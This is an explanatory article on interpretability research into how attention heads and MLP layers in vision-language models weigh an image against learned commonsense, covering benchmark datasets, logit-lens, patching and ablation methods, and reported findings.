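# Attention heads and MLP layers in vision-language models: where the choice between the image and commonsense is made

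## What does it mean for a model to answer from the image or from commonsense?

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. When it describes a photograph or finishes a sentence about a scene, it uses both the image and what it learned in training about how the world usually looks, such as that strawberries are red or that wolves howl at the moon. Most images match this knowledge. When an image contradicts it, the model still has to produce a next word, and experiments since 2025 have tried to trace which of its internal parts determine which word it produces. The model consists mostly of alternating attention and MLP layers. The experiments suggest that late attention layers tend to push the output towards what the image shows, while MLP layers tend to push it towards what is usual.

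*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests two open models on the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the text, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion parameters) assigns "moon" a probability of 78%, and Google's Gemma3 (12 billion) assigns it practically 100%. With an added picture of a wolf howling at the sun, LLaVA-NeXT assigns 26% to "sun" and 17% to "moon", while Gemma3 assigns 44% to "sun" and 0.02% to "moon". Both models then favor "sun" over "moon", LLaVA-NeXT only narrowly, but each assigns more than half of the probability to other words.

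Here, "sun" is the *image answer*, which matches what the picture shows, and "moon" is the *commonsense answer*, which matches what the model learned about the usual state of the world. Papers often call the image answer "counterfactual" and the commonsense answer "factual", "prior" or "parametric" (stored in the model's parameters). "Factual" is slightly misleading, since "moon" would be a wrong description of this picture. A model answers *from* the image only if the image is the reason its word matches, and establishing that requires a comparison. In the wolf example, comparison with the text-only run shows that "sun" overtakes "moon" only when the picture is present.

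### From the picture to the next word

The picture first goes through a vision encoder, a network that cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A connector, usually a small trained network, converts these vectors to the length that the language model works with. The resulting image tokens, often several hundred, sit in the input beside the text tokens as if they were words. Developers mostly assemble such models from existing parts. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models, including LLaVA models that join a CLIP or SigLIP vision encoder to a Llama-2, Mistral or Qwen2 language model. The language model has normally been trained on text before anyone connects it to an encoder, so it probably learned much of what it has learned about red strawberries before it processed any picture of one.

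From here on, every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. One transformer layer, which contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, then makes this update (normalisation steps left out):

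$$a_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\left(h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The attention layer at position $i$ takes as input the vectors at all positions up to and including $i$, while the MLP layer takes only the vector at position $i$.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. LLaVA-NeXT has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and Gemma3 has 48 layers with 16 heads each. Each head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at every position it can read, then takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights (the attention) depend on how well each source position matches the reading position. The head multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the reading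 position. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information from one token to another. An MLP layer transforms the information already at each position without moving any between positions.

The model predicts the next word from the last token position. After the final layer it multiplies the vector there by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and it then turns the logits into probabilities. For $n$ positions and $L$ layers, the vector that goes into this last step is a plain sum:

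$$h_n^{L} = h_n^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_n^{\ell} + m_n^{\ell}\right)$$

In the wolf sentence, the word at the last position is "the". Its starting vector $h_n^0$ encodes that word and contains no information about suns. An MLP layer at this position can therefore use the content of the picture only after an attention head, in the same layer or an earlier one, has brought it there.

Both answers depend on attention. The words "wolf" and "howling" also sit at other positions, so an MLP layer at the last position can't contribute anything useful about moons until attention has brought in enough of the sentence. "Moon" appears nowhere in the input, so the model has to supply it from its weights, either those of an MLP layer (long suspected of being the main store of facts) or those of an attention head. "Sun" has to come from the picture. An MLP layer can't fetch it from there, but once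 attention has brought in the picture's content, later MLP layers can amplify or counteract it, and the architecture doesn't determine which.

Image information can reach the last position directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that when a model has to name an object, the last position usually reads the image tokens directly. When the model has to say where one object lies relative to another, the information first passes to the question tokens, and the last position reads it from there. On either route, MLP layers at the earlier positions have already processed the information that a late attention head copies to the last position.

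All of this describes models that turn the image into tokens and feed them to a language model. Ortu and colleagues limit their conclusions to this design and caution that models that combine image and text in other ways may pass information between the two differently.

### Why researchers need a contradiction

A model shown a red strawberry and asked for its colour will very likely answer "red". This is no evidence that it used the picture, because the question alone would have produced the same word. If the model still says "red" when the picture is removed, its commonsense knowledge is enough to answer, but it may still have relied on the picture when it had one. The output begins to show which source the model followed only when the image and commonsense favour different words.

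*CounterCount* (2026) uses paired synthetic images to test whether models can count an attribute of a familiar subject. Across 16 models, accuracy is 91.6% when the image shows the usual count and 49.5% when it shows an unusual one. People score close to 100% on both. When the models are wrong, they mostly give the usual count, so a good part of the 91.6% must have come from knowing the subject rather than counting, which an ordinary test with only usual images would not reveal.

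Here the model often answers from knowledge rather than the picture, unlike in the wolf example. Which one it uses seems to depend a lot on the kind of question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built the WhatIfVis benchmark around this sort of variation, with conflicts over space and time, colour, count, size and weight. But the experiments on attention heads and MLP layers mostly use two older datasets, and their results depend a good deal on how those datasets were made.

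### WHOOPS-AHA!: odd scenes with unfinished sentences

The wolf example comes from WHOOPS-AHA!, which Ortu and colleagues made from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 implausible scenes with captions and explanations of what is wrong in each. For every scene, they had the language model GPT-4o write a sentence that names the subject, stops just before the odd part and gives no hint that anything is unusual. GPT-4o also made two lists of single words that could complete the sentence, one based on commonsense and one based on the image. For the wolf, the commonsense list includes "moon" and "night", and the image list includes "sun", "daylight" and "morning".

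Two other language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded the results and found the grammar almost perfect. The average grades for how well the completions fit common knowledge, or the oddity in the image, were 4.43 and 4.69 out of 5. To check the automatic grades, two graduate students rated only 20 items. Their rounded average for fit with common knowledge matched the automatic grade exactly in only 35% of cases and was within one point in 85%. That seems good enough for a dataset whose items then go through another filter, but it isn't strong evidence about any single sentence.

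The other filter depends on the model under study. From the commonsense list, the researchers took the word that the model rates highest when it has only the text, and from the image list, the word that it rates highest when it also has the picture. They dropped the cases in which an image word was already more probable without the picture, which left 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. In every remaining example, the model therefore favours the commonsense word when it has only the text, and any shift away from that word is due to the picture. With the picture present, the commonsense word remains more probable in only 27% of LLaVA-NeXT's examples and 24% of Gemma3's. The analysis follows one word on each side and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which held most of the probability in the wolf example.

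### Visual CounterFact: recoloured and resized objects

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) took a more controlled approach, using objects with a well-known colour. They found some of these objects in a study where people had listed the typical features of things, counting a colour if at least 30% of participants named it. They found others by asking GPT-4o about the categories in two standard image collections. They then collected photographs of the objects on white backgrounds and kept the best one for each, which left 575 objects.

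Each false colour in *Visual Counterfact* was drawn at random from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT rated least likely when asked what colour the object is. Near misses, such as orange for red, were left out. The object was then cut out with a segmentation model and only its hue was changed, which preserved its texture and shading. The dataset page lists an orange Arctic fox, a green ambulance and a blue Granny Smith. It also shows that an object can have several commonsense answers. Red, green and yellow all count as usual for an apple, which is blue in the altered picture.

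For the size half of the dataset, GPT-4o estimated the real dimensions of objects, and the researchers paired objects whose sizes (height times width) differ at least tenfold. The altered picture shows the normally smaller object at 250 by 250 pixels and the larger one at 80 by 80, so a fly, for example, looks larger than a strawberry. Both objects touch the same dashed line so that the one drawn smaller doesn't just look farther away. There are 877 such pairs, and the whole dataset, including the original images, has 2,904 images.

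Each picture goes with two questions. "What color is this strawberry?" asks about the picture. "What color are most strawberries?" asks about the world, and the right answer remains "red" however blue the strawberry in the picture may be. The accuracies that Golovanevsky and colleagues report for colour make the case for conflicts rather well:

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", altered colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", altered colour |
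|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models score nearly the same on "this" and "most" questions when the pictures are unaltered, so you can't tell from those scores that they treat the questions differently. When the pictures are altered, accuracy holds up on the "this" questions but falls sharply on the "most" questions. The models can evidently report the false colour, but they are bad at ignoring it when asked about strawberries in general. For size the drop is even steeper, from 96.6% to 23.2% in Qwen2-VL.

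This makes Visual CounterFact a somewhat different test from WHOOPS-AHA!. A "most" question in Visual CounterFact calls for the commonsense answer, so "blue" is a mistake, whereas "The wolf is howling at the" in WHOOPS-AHA! calls for neither answer, and "sun" is a good ending if the picture is supposed to count. When a model shifts from "blue" to "red" because the question changed from "this" to "most", part of what happens inside it may be a response to the wording, as well as any weighing of picture against memory. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) use the same pictures with "here" and "usually" in the questions in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, and they name this as a limitation of their design. Ortu and colleagues also tried the neutral wording "The color of the strawberry is" with the same pictures, as a check on their main results.

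The papers also use different portions of the dataset. Golovanevsky and colleagues count 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use 493 colour and 727 size examples, and Lietzow and colleagues have 469 colour examples and leave size out. Lietzow and colleagues then keep an altered picture only if the model gives the false colour to the "here" question and the true colour to the "usually" question. Qwen-VL 3B, one of the five models they tested, gets the "usually" question right for only 17.7% of altered pictures, so at most about 83 of the 469 remain for that model. The pictures kept are those on which the model can answer from commonsense, whereas WHOOPS-AHA! keeps its examples whichever answer the model favours once it is shown the picture. Percentages from two papers may therefore describe quite different samples, even when both papers name the same dataset.

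### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

The blue strawberry sets an image against learned knowledge. One answer is in the input, and the other is in the model's weights.

A caption in the prompt can also contradict the image, as when the text says "a photo of a dog" and the photo shows a cat. The model's knowledge of the world favors neither answer, since dogs and cats are equally ordinary. Both answers are in the input, at different positions, and attention has to carry either one to the last position. There is therefore little architectural reason to expect attention and MLP layers to favor different answers. Largely for this reason, Ortu and colleagues distinguish their work from research on captions. They study conflicts between the image and commonsense knowledge that the prompt doesn't state.

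The oldest of these research problems is text-only. If a language model is given a passage stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asked where the tower is, the passage conflicts with what the model has learned. Lietzow and colleagues describe the blue strawberry as the multimodal analogue of this case, with the altered picture in the role of the false passage. Ortu and colleagues likewise carried over methods from their earlier study of text-only models. In both cases the input conflicts with knowledge stored in the weights, but the analogy is looser in how the input supplies its answer. An attention head can copy the word "Rome" from the passage, whereas some part of the model has to turn a patch of blue pixels into "blue" before it can compete with "red".

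Real prompts can mix these conflicts. If a picture of a blue strawberry is captioned "a red strawberry", the picture conflicts with both the caption and the model's knowledge. If the model answers "red", we can't tell from the answer whether it came from the caption or from that knowledge.

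## How can a preference be measured in one attention head or MLP layer?

Researchers have to examine a model's components (single attention heads, whole attention layers or MLP layers) directly, because the model's answer doesn't show which of them favoured it. They can read a component's output as scores for words (the logit lens), replace that output with the output from another run (activation patching) or remove it (ablation). Ortu et al. and Lietzow et al. both measure at the last token position, so their results largely miss what components do at the image tokens.

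### Reading an output as scores for words

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, just as the model does with its final vector. When that vector is the output of one component, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls the method direct logit attribution.

It works because the final vector is a sum of all the components' outputs. The one complication is a normalisation step, which divides this sum by a number $\sigma$ that depends on its overall size. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, keep $\sigma$ at its value from the real run, and each logit then splits into one part per component. For a component with output $c$ at the last token position, the part that goes to token $t$ is

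$$s_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

where $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $t$ (with the fixed weights of the normalisation step included). The component's preference between two words is the difference between their scores.

Take the wolf howling at the sun, with invented numbers for one transformer layer:

| Invented example | "sun" | "moon" | "sun" minus "moon" |
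|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer adds | 1.6 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| MLP layer adds | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Together | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The attention layer favours the image answer, "sun", by 1.2, and the MLP layer favours the commonsense answer, "moon", by 0.9, so together they favour "sun" by 0.3. If nothing else contributed, the model would give "sun" about 1.35 times the probability of "moon", since $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. But the other layers also add to the scores. If they favour "moon" by 0.5 in total, "moon" has the higher final score, by 0.2.

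The difference also doesn't show how much each word's score changed. An attention layer that added nothing to the score of "sun" and subtracted 1.2 from the score of "moon" would have the same difference of +1.2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore advise checking each word's score as well, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

All of this shows only that the component's output points towards a word, not that the model would have answered differently without that output.

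### How often is not how strongly

Ortu and colleagues apply the lens to each attention and MLP layer and then count. Their measure is the share of examples in which the layer's output scores the commonsense answer above the image answer, minus one half:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s_{\text{commonsense}}(c_i) > s_{\text{image}}(c_i)\right] - 0.5$$

This measure, called "factual preference strength", runs from −0.5 (always the image answer) to +0.5 (always the commonsense answer). The name is a little misleading, because a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5.

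Suppose that layer A favours the commonsense answer by 0.1 in 90 of 100 examples and the image answer by 3 in the other 10. Layer B favours the commonsense answer by 2 in 60 examples and the image answer by 0.5 in 40. These numbers are again invented:

| Invented example | Count measure $P$ | Average lead of the commonsense answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | +0.40 | −0.21 |
| Layer B | +0.10 | +1.00 |

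Layer A scores much higher for commonsense than layer B by the count, but on average it pushes towards the image, and most of the push towards commonsense comes from layer B. So if an attention layer scores −0.3 and an MLP layer scores +0.3, we can't tell whether they cancel out or which has more influence on the answer.

The average lead is easy to compute from the same data. Ortu, Jin and colleagues reported it in their earlier paper on text-only models, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), for prompts that contradict a known fact. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), found that in the small language model GPT-2 the lead of the prompt's false answer peaks at about 1.3 in attention layers and about 0.7 in MLP layers. An advantage of the count is that a few extreme examples can't dominate it. It also doesn't depend on $\sigma$, since dividing both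 scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

Its zero point is less reliable because it assumes that a layer without any preference would split the examples evenly. If the commonsense words are more frequent in general, a layer that only makes frequent words more likely will score above zero without retrieving any knowledge about wolves.

### Early layers are hard to read

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that the logit lens does have such biases, at least when applied to the whole residual stream of text-only models. They averaged the probability the lens gives each word over many texts and compared it with the average probability in the model's real output. In most layers of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), the two distributions differ by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs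 of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differ by 0.0068 bits.

The main reason they give is that layers represent the same information in different ways, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last one. Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer $\ell$, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which they train until the reading resembles the model's final output as closely as possible:

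$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise finds the plain lens hard to trust in early layers, where rare words dominate its top predictions.

A single component's output stays in the sum unless something cancels it, so $s_t(c)$ correctly gives its direct contribution at any depth. But an early layer may write the picture's content in a form that later layers still have to turn into a word, so it can score near zero and still affect the choice between "sun" and "moon". Ortu and colleagues call the lens an approximate diagnostic, and their main findings concern late layers, where it is more reliable.

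### Replacing an output with one from another run

Activation patching changes a component's output to see whether the answer changes with it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers store its activations.
2. It processes "The Colosseum is in", and they record the output.
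3. It processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation matters for which city it names.

Lietzow and colleagues use the same picture, such as one of a blue strawberry, in both runs, but ask their "here" question in one run and their "usually" question in the other. The *source* run supplies the activation and the *target* run receives it. They patch in both directions, replacing the residual stream after a whole layer, the output of one attention head, or the output of one MLP layer.

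To measure the effect, they take the logit of the commonsense answer minus that of the image answer, here "red" minus "blue", and call this difference $\Delta$. The *restoration score* is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Say that "red" leads by 3 in the "usually" run and "blue" leads by 2 in the "here" run (invented numbers once more). Patching one head from the "usually" run into the "here" run puts "red" ahead by 0.5. The score is then

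$$R = \frac{0.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5$$

The head has moved the target run halfway to the source run. A score of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means the patched run has the same difference as the source run. The score is negative if the patch pushes the other way. For example, if the lead of "blue" had grown from 2 to 3, $R$ would be −0.2.

Lietzow and colleagues also report the *flip rate*, the share of examples in which the intervention changes the model's top answer. With $\hat{t}_i$ as the top token after the intervention and $t_i^{*}$ as the top token before it,

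$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{t}_i \neq t_i^{*}\right]$$

In the strawberry example, the lead passes from "blue" to "red", which would normally count as a flip. If "blue" had started ahead by 4, a patch with the same $R$ of 0.5 would have left it ahead by 0.5, so the answer would not have flipped. Under this formula, a change to any other word counts as a flip, even if that word is neither "red" nor "blue". For ablations, Lietzow and colleagues describe the flip rate more narrowly, as the share of answers that change to the competing answer.

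Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to yes-or-no measures for finding the relevant components. If "red" leads by 2.5 logits and three heads each contribute 1 to that lead, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all three flips it. Lietzow and colleagues saw this in Qwen-VL 7B, where 85.5% of the examples they flipped by removing a group of heads could not be flipped by removing any single head.

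To form such groups, they average each head's restoration scores in both directions and find the main axis along which the heads differ. Heads more than two standard deviations out on the positive side are the "promoting" heads, which move the answer towards that of the source run. Those equally far out on the negative side are "suppressing" heads. Together these make up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads, but I wouldn't read much into that percentage,

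 because in a normal distribution about 4.6% of values lie beyond two standard deviations anyway. What the heads do when removed is better evidence.

A high restoration score shows that a component's output is *sufficient* to move the answer in that target run, but that output may depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching the neuron's output into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that output already reflects the information the head copied. Patching only the head's output restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing.

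### Removing an output

Ablation tests whether a component is *necessary*. In zero ablation, the simplest form, researchers set the component's output to zero and run the rest of the model unchanged. If the answer to the "usually" question changes from "red" to "blue", that component was necessary for the answer "red".

If either of two heads can supply "red", each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both heads, removing either one breaks the answer, but patching in only one doesn't restore it, because each is necessary but not sufficient.

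Zero is also an odd replacement value. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. A component whose output is always far from zero may leave later layers with an input unlike anything they normally receive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives:

- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many inputs.
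- Resample ablation inserts its output on another, randomly drawn input.
- Optimal ablation inserts a constant, chosen so that the model's performance suffers as little as possible.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. Let $a$ be an activation in the run under study, $a'$ its value in a contrasting run and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

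$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two runs, and −1 inserts the value from the contrasting run. Suppose an activation is 8 under the "usually" question and 4 under the "here" question. The midpoint is 6, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of $2 \times 6 / (-4) = -3$. This pushes the activation well past its value for "here" instead of just removing the signal for "usually". If the answer changes to "blue", the push may be part of the reason. Ahmad and colleagues worked with text-only models that judge statements true or false, so it isn't clear how often this happens in the strawberry experiments, which use zero ablation.

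An ablation can also damage the model more generally. Heimersheim and Nanda note that damage tends to even out the logits, which shrinks the lead of whichever answer was ahead and can look like the loss of a specific preference. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the same ablation leaves other answers intact, as Lietzow and colleagues do by also testing each ablation on the "here" question.

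### Direct effects, indirect effects and compensation

The logit lens and ablation can disagree about the same component because they measure different effects. McGrath and colleagues define the *direct effect* of a change as its effect on the output when every other component keeps its original output. The *total effect* also includes the resulting changes in all later components, and the *indirect effect* is the part that passes through them. For zero ablation with $\sigma$ held fixed, the direct effect has the same size as the logit-lens score, but actually running the ablation measures the total effect.

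In a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues often found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component should also disrupt the components that use its output. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. If the same held in the wolf example, removing the attention layer would reduce the lead of "sun" by only 0.36 instead of 1.2.

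Some of the compensation occurs even when no other component changes its output. Removing a component's output can make the final vector smaller, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect by removing a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where the removal can't change any other component's output.

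Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. They dispute the alternative account, in which backup components switch on after an ablation. Of the 81 later directions they tested (individual neurons and similar units), 68 had contributions that changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component was unimportant in the intact model.

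The logit lens can also overstate a component's role when later components erase what it wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer language model, where heads in a later layer removed, on average, about 61% of an early head's apparent contribution to the logits. The lens showed this early head favouring "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard, but it showed the same preference when the head received unrelated text. The head's output happened to point towards "bottom" regardless of the sentence.

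### What an MLP layer adds depends on attention

In the wolf example, the MLP layer favours "moon" by 0.9. The layer's input includes the output of the attention layer just before it, so this preference may not come from knowledge stored in the MLP layer.

An MLP layer is nonlinear, so its output can't be divided into a part due to the incoming residual stream and a part due to the attention layer's output. For example, a neuron might output only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. If the residual stream supplies 0.6 and the attention layer another 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.2. It would output nothing with either input alone, so there is no sensible way to divide the 0.2 between them. A normalisation step just before the MLP layer makes the two contributions even harder to separate, because it rescales both by the size of their sum.

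Several different processes could therefore produce the same preference for "moon". The MLP layer may retrieve "moon" from its weights once attention has brought in "wolf" and "howling", or it may amplify a weak "moon" signal that an attention head has already written. It may also only lower "sun" because attention has raised it, as the late MLP layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiments lower whichever word is leading. This last kind of MLP layer would look like a source of commonsense whenever the word that matches the picture is leading, even if it contained no knowledge about wolves.

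Path patching helps tell these apart. It passes a changed activation to one chosen component and leaves the inputs to all the others unchanged. Researchers can then change what an attention layer sends to a particular MLP layer without changing the attention layer's direct contribution to the logits. This shows how much the MLP layer's output depends on that input, but it still doesn't give separate shares that add up to a total.

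### Changing the picture or changing the question

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts locates components that process the person, but misses those that detect in both cases that the answer is a country.

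In the strawberry example, researchers can keep the blue picture and change "here" to "usually" in the question, which identifies components that respond to the question. If a head carries "blue" equally in both runs, swapping its output between them will have no effect. Researchers can also keep the question and change the picture from a red strawberry to a blue one, which identifies components that carry the colour and excludes those that only process the question.

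Lietzow and colleagues mainly change the question but also tried changing the picture. In Qwen-VL 3B, removing the promoting heads found in each way had nearly opposite results:

| Promoting heads found by changing | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| The picture | 1.4% | 40.6% |

The difference is less clear in some models. In PaliGemma 3B, the heads found by changing the picture flip 35.7% of "usually" answers and 17.4% of "here" answers. Across the five models, 61% of the heads found by changing the picture are also found by changing the question. Still, testing only one of these changes in Qwen-VL 3B would have given a very different idea of what its important heads do.

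The same holds for MLP layers. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) patched LLaVA-1.5 and an older vision-language model, BLIP, using pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. Changing the picture made middle MLP layers look important, while changing the text made early and middle ones look important. When they added random noise to the image instead, only the last MLP layers stood out in BLIP. Zhang and Nanda had already found a similar effect with text. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another real word did. They suspect noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend realistic replacements.

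Neither contrast alone isolates the choice between picture and knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues suggest testing all four combinations of the two pictures and two questions, but leave that experiment to future work. A component that takes part in the choice should respond more strongly to the blue strawberry with the "usually" question than the separate effects of picture and question would predict.

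## Do late attention layers favour the image and MLP layers favour commonsense?

Late attention layers mostly favour the image and MLP layers mostly favour commonsense in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3, the two models that Ortu and colleagues tested. The idea of this division comes largely from their paper, which appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They gave both models the odd pictures and unfinished sentences from WHOOPS-AHA!, and used the logit lens at the last token position to see which of two words each component's output favoured.

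The researchers took the commonsense word ("moon") from the text-only run and the image word ("sun") from the run with the image. If the model's tokenizer split a word into several tokens, they used only the first. They analysed 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3.

This way of choosing gives the image word a small advantage, because its high score comes from the same run that the researchers then analysed. Adding the picture may have raised "night" above "moon", but the comparison still uses "moon". A final score is the sum of what the components add, so a word with a high final score will tend to get large contributions from many of them. This advantage applies to both attention and MLP layers, so it can't explain why they lean in opposite directions. If anything, it makes the MLP layers' lean towards commonsense look smaller than it is.

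### Whole layers

In LLaVA-NeXT, the attention layers increasingly favour the image word from about layer 15 of 32, and do so most strongly in the last four layers. The MLP layers favour the commonsense word, especially in the upper layers, with a peak in the last one. Gemma3 shows much the same pattern. Its attention tends to favour the image word more in higher layers, while its MLP layers lean more towards the commonsense word.

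The measure counts examples, not how strongly a layer favours either word, and this matters a good deal in LLaVA-NeXT's last layer. The MLP layer there favours commonsense more often than any other, and only the step that turns the vector into scores comes after it. Yet the image word still scores higher in roughly three quarters of the examples. In many of these, the last MLP layer must therefore be pushing towards "moon" too weakly to overcome the lead "sun" already has.

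Ortu and colleagues connect the MLP result with earlier studies in which upper MLP layers of text-only models retrieved facts. But the image word is usually ahead in WHOOPS-AHA!, so MLP layers that only lower the leading word, like those that McGrath and colleagues found, would give much the same result. Splitting the examples by which word is ahead could distinguish these explanations. A layer that retrieves commonsense should favour the commonsense word in both groups, while a layer that lowers the leading word should favour it only when the image word is ahead.

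Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, made a split of this kind, though with a different test and an older model, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters). They used 50 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in the picture, to be answered "yes" or "no". Their questions come from its "adversarial" part, which asks about absent objects that often appear together with the ones shown. For each layer, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream before and after the layer added its output, and took the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the wrong answer's. Unlike the count, this measures how strongly a layer pushes. Summed over layers and averaged over questions, the results were:

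| Push towards the right answer | Attention layers | All MLP layers | MLP layers 16–22 | MLP layer 18 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered correctly (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | +6.0 |
| Model answered wrongly (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −2.4 |

Attention pushes towards the right answer even when the model gets the question wrong, which fits the idea that it favours the image. MLP layers 16 to 22 push towards the wrong answer when the model is wrong, and Guo and colleagues take this as the model's expectations about language overriding the image. But when the model is right, the same layers push towards the right answer seven times as strongly as all the attention layers together, so MLP layers don't always oppose the image. They may be using the image information that attention has gathered to produce a "yes" or a "no", which an attention head can't simply copy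 from a patch of pixels.

Subtracting one column from another gives the total for the MLP layers outside 16 to 22, which is −6.7 when the model is right and +1.5 when it is wrong. In both cases these layers push against the answer the model gives, as they would if they lowered whichever word was leading. This makes the simple reading, in which MLP layers supply commonsense and attention supplies the picture, less certain than the counts suggest. It doesn't settle what the last MLP layers do in WHOOPS-AHA!, because there were only ten wrong answers, and a right answer on POPE needn't contradict commonsense, so an MLP layer could push towards it from memory.

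### Forty heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a layer that favours the image overall can still contain heads that favour commonsense. Ortu and colleagues therefore repeated the count for every head, 1,024 in LLaVA-NeXT and 768 in Gemma3. Only a small fraction of heads have a strong and consistent preference, and these are mostly in the final layers. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most consistently favour the image word and the 20 that most consistently favour the commonsense word. On average, the commonsense-favouring heads score the commonsense word higher in 85% of examples, and the image-favouring heads do so in 15%.

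Luck does not explain these heads' shares, even though they are the extremes of a ranking of a thousand heads. For a head with no preference, the share over 436 independent examples would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so 85% is more than 14 standard deviations from an even split. A steady bias is harder to rule out. A head that always raises common words would favour "moon" over an unusual alternative across many pictures, and it would count as knowledge-favouring.

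The researchers took 20 heads of each kind, so the equal numbers don't show which kind is more common or has more influence. The ranking, which Lietzow and colleagues call correlational, can also miss heads. Most of the heads that proved necessary in their ablations hardly write the answer word, so a logit lens would rank them low.

### Where these heads read from

If the image-favouring heads carry the picture's content to the last position, one would expect them to place much of their attention on image tokens. They do:

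| Share of attention on the image, at the last token position | LLaVA-NeXT | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 image-favouring heads | 61% | 52% |
| 20 knowledge-favouring heads | 29% | 25% |
| Average over all heads | 22% | 22% |

Ortu and colleagues infer from this that visual information reaches the last position directly, in late layers and with little processing. The numbers are compatible with that, but they are weaker evidence that a head matters because it attends to the image, and the knowledge-favouring heads also attend to the image slightly more than average.

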